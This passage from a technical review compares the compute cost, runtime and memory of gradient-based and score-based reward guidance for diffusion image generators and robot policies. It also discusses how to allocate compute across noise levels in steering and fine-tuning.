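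Timings by Jeon and Kim on FLUX.2-klein-4B give a rough check of that factor. When they moved the altered attention layer nine blocks closer to the output, the backward pass took 0.43 seconds less over four sampling steps, and rerunning the blocks forward took 0.15 seconds less. Going backward through a block therefore took nearly three times as long as going forward.

With a factor of two, a shallow first-order step takes $3 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 4.8$ units of compute, so 50 steps take 240. The table compares this with other methods under three conditions. In the "expensive reward" column, a reward call takes 100 units instead of 0.1, as it might with a very large vision-language model. The last column goes back to 0.1 and counts only the passes that must run sequentially, assuming enough hardware to run all candidates at once.

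| Guidance | Cheap reward | Expensive reward | Cheap reward, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learned value | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Shallow first-order | 240 | 15,225 | 240 |
| Fixed set of 50 five-step images, as in LiDAR | 330 | 5,325 | 56 |
| Zeroth-order, 4 candidates, one step ahead | 366 | 20,346 | 129 |
| Zeroth-order, 16 candidates, one step ahead | 1,314 | 81,234 | 129 |
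| Deep first-order, to the finished sample | 3,915 | 18,900 | 3,915 |
| Zeroth-order, 4 candidates, full rollouts | 5,070 | 25,050 | 1,305 |

When the reward takes little compute to evaluate, shallow first-order guidance uses about as much compute as generating and scoring five unguided images. The extra compute for one gradient is enough to score only two or three candidates one step ahead. For a linear reward and a latent the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5's, a gradient estimated from so few scores has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. Computing the gradient directly is therefore a much better use of compute here, unless its bias is severe. If a backward pass takes as much compute as three forward passes instead of two, the first-order total rises to 320, which does not change the ranking.

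When the reward takes a lot of compute to evaluate, the number of reward calls determines nearly all of the compute used. Full rollouts with four candidates use 14 times as much compute as a one-step lookahead when the reward takes little compute, but only 1.2 times as much when it takes a lot. In the second case, it makes sense to finish each sample before scoring it. A fixed set needs only 50 reward calls. The learned value model makes no reward calls during sampling, but training it requires scores for many images.

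Parallel hardware mainly helps zeroth-order methods. Sixteen candidates run in parallel take no longer than four, and both finish sooner than the first-order method, whose backward pass must wait for the forward pass. But parallelism doesn't reduce the total compute. One large image may already fully occupy a single GPU, in which case running more candidates at once would save little time.

### Measured time and memory

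Kim measured the time and peak memory needed for one 1024 × 1024 image on an H100 GPU. The Stable Diffusion models took 100 steps and FLUX.1-dev took 28:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 54.5 s, 43.9 GB | 83.5 s, 66.6 GB | 43.6 s, 41.7 GB |
| StitchVM | 17.8 s, 18.9 GB | 36.8 s, 34.9 GB | 9.9 s, 32.2 GB |
| VaLoP | 30.4 s, 24.6 GB | 61.6 s, 52.2 GB | 28.6 s, 33.8 GB |
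| VaLoP-Fast | 15.4 s, 18.6 GB | 31.1 s, 34.7 GB | 8.6 s, 31.0 GB |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPS, which ran in StitchVM's original code while the other three ran in Kim's optimised version. In the original code, StitchVM took 19.0 seconds and 28.2 GB on the Medium model. The optimisations therefore made StitchVM only 6% faster but cut its memory by a third. If DPS would benefit similarly, most of its extra time comes from the method itself, but a good part of its extra memory comes from the unoptimised code.

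Using the compute figures in the worked budget, VaLoP's total would be 225, nearly as much as DPS's, because it also backpropagates through the generator. In practice, it took little more than half as long as DPS on the Medium model. One likely reason is that DPS runs the decoder forward and backward at full resolution in every step, while VaLoP doesn't need the decoder for guidance. VaLoP also backpropagates through only the prompted half of classifier-free guidance at noise levels below 0.8.

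Whether the backward pass is worth the extra compute depends on the generator. On FLUX.1-dev, VaLoP took almost three times as long as StitchVM, partly because it recomputed layer outputs to save memory. The backward pass hardly improved the HPSv2 score, so a lookahead without it is probably the better choice there. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, VaLoP-Fast was the fastest of the four methods and had the highest HPSv2 score.

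Methods that use only reward scores can save even more memory. Kim and colleagues generated four images at a time with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an A100 GPU. LiDAR used 8.9 GiB, the same as unguided sampling, while the gradient methods Universal Guidance and DATE used 28.2 and 24.7 GiB. On the larger SDXL, both gradient methods ran out of memory with four images at a time, so the images were generated one by one.

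### Costs paid before sampling

The times for StitchVM and VaLoP exclude training the value model, which takes about 10 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. StitchVM saved 36.7 seconds per image compared with DPS, so the time saved would equal the training time after roughly 1,000 images. This estimate is rough because the training and the timing used different resolutions. Each new reward also needs a new value model, so a method that needs no training is a better choice for someone who wants a dozen images with an unusual reward.

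VaLoP-Fast also requires training a correction network. To create the training targets, Kim ran VaLoP on a set of prompts and saved eight noisy states from each run. For each state, Kim pulled the actual value gradient and four random vectors back through the generator, which took five backward passes. On the Medium model, VaLoP-Fast saves 15 seconds per image over VaLoP, so it takes 240 images to recover each GPU-hour of this preparation. The network also works for other rewards, although each one needs a quick fit of the guidance strength.

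For robot policies, the correction network is specific to a task. On SmolVLA, the policy used for LIBERO, the network took less than half as long to train as AGF's, because its targets require backpropagation through one step instead of the whole trajectory. Once trained, it added 3 to 5% to the policy's running time. The full version of VaLoP took 2.05 seconds per sequence of actions on SmolVLA, compared with 0.46 seconds for VaLoP-Fast, and that difference could matter a great deal on a moving robot.

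LiDAR takes extra time up front for each prompt. On SDXL, creating and scoring 100 one-step images added about 37 seconds to a batch of four. A user who generates 64 images from the same prompt can reuse the scored images, which makes the extra time per image small.

### Which noise levels repay the effort

Early sampling steps determine an image's contents and layout, and late steps refine texture and colour. A reward for correct object counts therefore requires good guidance in the early, high-noise steps, while an aesthetic reward can improve a lot in the late, low-noise steps. Shallow first-order estimates are most biased early in sampling. Zeroth-order estimates have the highest variance late in sampling, although the rise in variance matters less in steering than in fine-tuning.

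Using scores early and gradients late would suit these weaknesses, but full rollouts are also longest early on. We can work out how to divide a fixed budget. Suppose that random error at step $i$ harms the final sample by $w_i / K_i$, and that each continuation from that step costs $c_i$. The total harm is smallest when

$$K_i \propto \sqrt{w_i / c_i}$$

A full rollout takes 49 passes from the first of 50 steps and 4 passes from the step with four steps left after it. If errors at both steps are equally harmful, the later step should get 3.5 times as many continuations. They should get equal numbers only if an error at the early step is about 12 times as harmful as one at the later step. With a one-step lookahead, a continuation takes the same number of passes at every step, so the allocation depends only on how harmful errors are at each step.

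Kim tested single guided steps on 16 noisy states from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in each of four noise ranges. Kim moved each state a small fixed distance along the guidance and averaged the resulting HPSv2 scores over eight random continuations. DPS and StitchVM both helped less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. Some of this drop would occur even with exact guidance, because a small change to a very noisy state has little effect on the finished image. VaLoP helped most at intermediate noise and only matched StitchVM at low noise. A sampler could therefore probably skip the pullback in the late steps and save much of the compute it needs.

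Dai and colleagues tested where to search when the sampler uses only scores. Their method follows the path of the noisy image through sampling, reduced to three dimensions, and searches at the six steps where the path bends most sharply. On FLUX.1-dev, they compared this with other choices of steps, using 1,000 generator evaluations each time:

| Steps searched after the starting noise | ImageReward | GenEval |
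|---|---|---|
| None | 1.420 | 0.741 |
| All | 1.407 | 0.737 |
| Early | 1.408 | 0.730 |
| Middle | 1.452 | 0.748 |
| Late | 1.421 | 0.741 |
| Sharpest bends | 1.470 | 0.754 |

Searching everywhere was slightly worse than searching only the starting noise, and early steps were the worst place to search. Dai and colleagues attribute this to early changes disrupting the structure of the image. But their method scores intermediate candidates at the one-step denoised estimate, which is least reliable at high noise. Early search may have failed because it chose the wrong candidates, in which case a deeper lookahead could make it useful. The differences are also small. With two images for each of 553 prompts, the GenEval gap between early and middle steps is about one standard error.

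### Reallocating compute in fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed tests of how to allocate compute, but only for fine-tuning. They started with TempFlow-GRPO, which uses the same number of branches at every step it trains. Its estimates vary most at low noise, where it gives the updates little weight and often clips them, discarding those that would change the model too much. It therefore runs many rollouts at these steps but makes little use of them.

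With an aesthetic reward, Lee and colleagues made the clipping limit comparable across steps and moved branches toward low-noise steps. One step remained so noisy that they switched it off and gave its branches to the others. Dividing those branches evenly raised the reward faster than TempFlow-GRPO did, and allocating them by variance worked best. The trade-off between reward and distance from the pretrained model stayed about the same.

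For GenEval, they instead concentrated the branches at high noise, where sampling determines which objects appear. With this fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.97 using an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute. The fivefold reduction is approximate because Lee and colleagues read the baseline's results from a graph in the TempFlow-GRPO paper rather than rerunning it. They also could not check whether their model had drifted further from the pretrained one than TempFlow-GRPO's had.

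A third experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps. The baseline, PCPO, took a single continuation at every step, which made all 50 updates very noisy. Using many continuations at a few steps and none at the rest gave fewer but more reliable updates, and improved both training speed and the trade-off between reward and drift.

For first-order methods, Lee and colleagues replaced the gradient at the denoised estimate with the gradient at the finished image. They applied it without backpropagating through the generator and gave more weight to high-noise steps. Rewards rose considerably faster on both Stable Diffusion models. This change takes little compute in fine-tuning, because training has already produced the finished image and can use its gradient at every step of the trajectory. A steered sampler has to choose each step before the finished image exists. Looking ahead to a finished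 image at every step of a 50-step run would take 1,225 extra forward passes, so the compute saving doesn't apply to steered sampling.

The argument for allocating compute unevenly applies better to steering, because it depends on where estimates are useful and how much compute they take. The best allocation for steering may still differ.

### Gradients against scores at equal compute

None of the tests on image models by Kim, Kim and colleagues, Jeon and Kim or Dai and colleagues gives first-order and zeroth-order guidance the same compute on one differentiable reward. The closest is Kim and colleagues' comparison of LiDAR with gradient guidance. All methods used ImageReward, and the times are for four SDXL images:

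| Method | ImageReward | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, 100 steps | 0.72 | 42 s |
| No guidance, 250 steps | 0.75 | 104 s |
| Universal Guidance | 0.75 | 334 s |
| DATE | 0.96 | 272 s |
| LiDAR, 50 eight-step images | 0.99 | 98 s |
| LiDAR, 100 one-step images | 1.01 | 79 s |

LiDAR scored higher in less than half the time. Kim and colleagues also varied each method's running time by changing the number of images in LiDAR's set and how often DATE computed a gradient. LiDAR did better at every running time they tested and reached DATE's best GenEval score 9.5 times faster. Part of this gap comes from the memory limit, which forced the gradient methods to generate images one by one. The test also compares complete methods, and LiDAR reuses one set of scores throughout sampling, so the results are little evidence about estimators that need fresh candidates at every step.

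Jeon and Kim's results suggest the opposite. On FLUX.2-klein-4B, soft value-based decoding reached a PickScore of 23.39, slightly above DPS but well below the 25.29 of RadAG, which uses gradients, and it took longer than either. However, they used only four sampling steps, which gives a method that selects candidates few chances to improve the image.

Dai and colleagues compared methods at equal running times, but only methods that use reward values without gradients. On FLUX.1-dev, their search scored 0.702 on GenEval in 50 seconds and 0.758 in 250 seconds, while best-of-N scored 0.685 and 0.716 in the same times. Their reward, ImageReward, is differentiable, so they could have included a gradient method.

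Kim's robot control experiments are the closest to a matched test because they use the same critic for all methods. On LIBERO, choosing the best of several unguided action sequences took 0.463 seconds and succeeded 63.0% of the time, while AGF, which uses learned gradients, took 0.460 seconds and succeeded 65.7% of the time. With 1,500 episodes per method, this difference is about one and a half standard errors. On RoboCasa, choosing the best sequence did slightly better, succeeding 46.7% of the time against 45.9% for AGF, again at nearly equal times. AGF also needed separate training for each task, which these times exclude, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor either approach.
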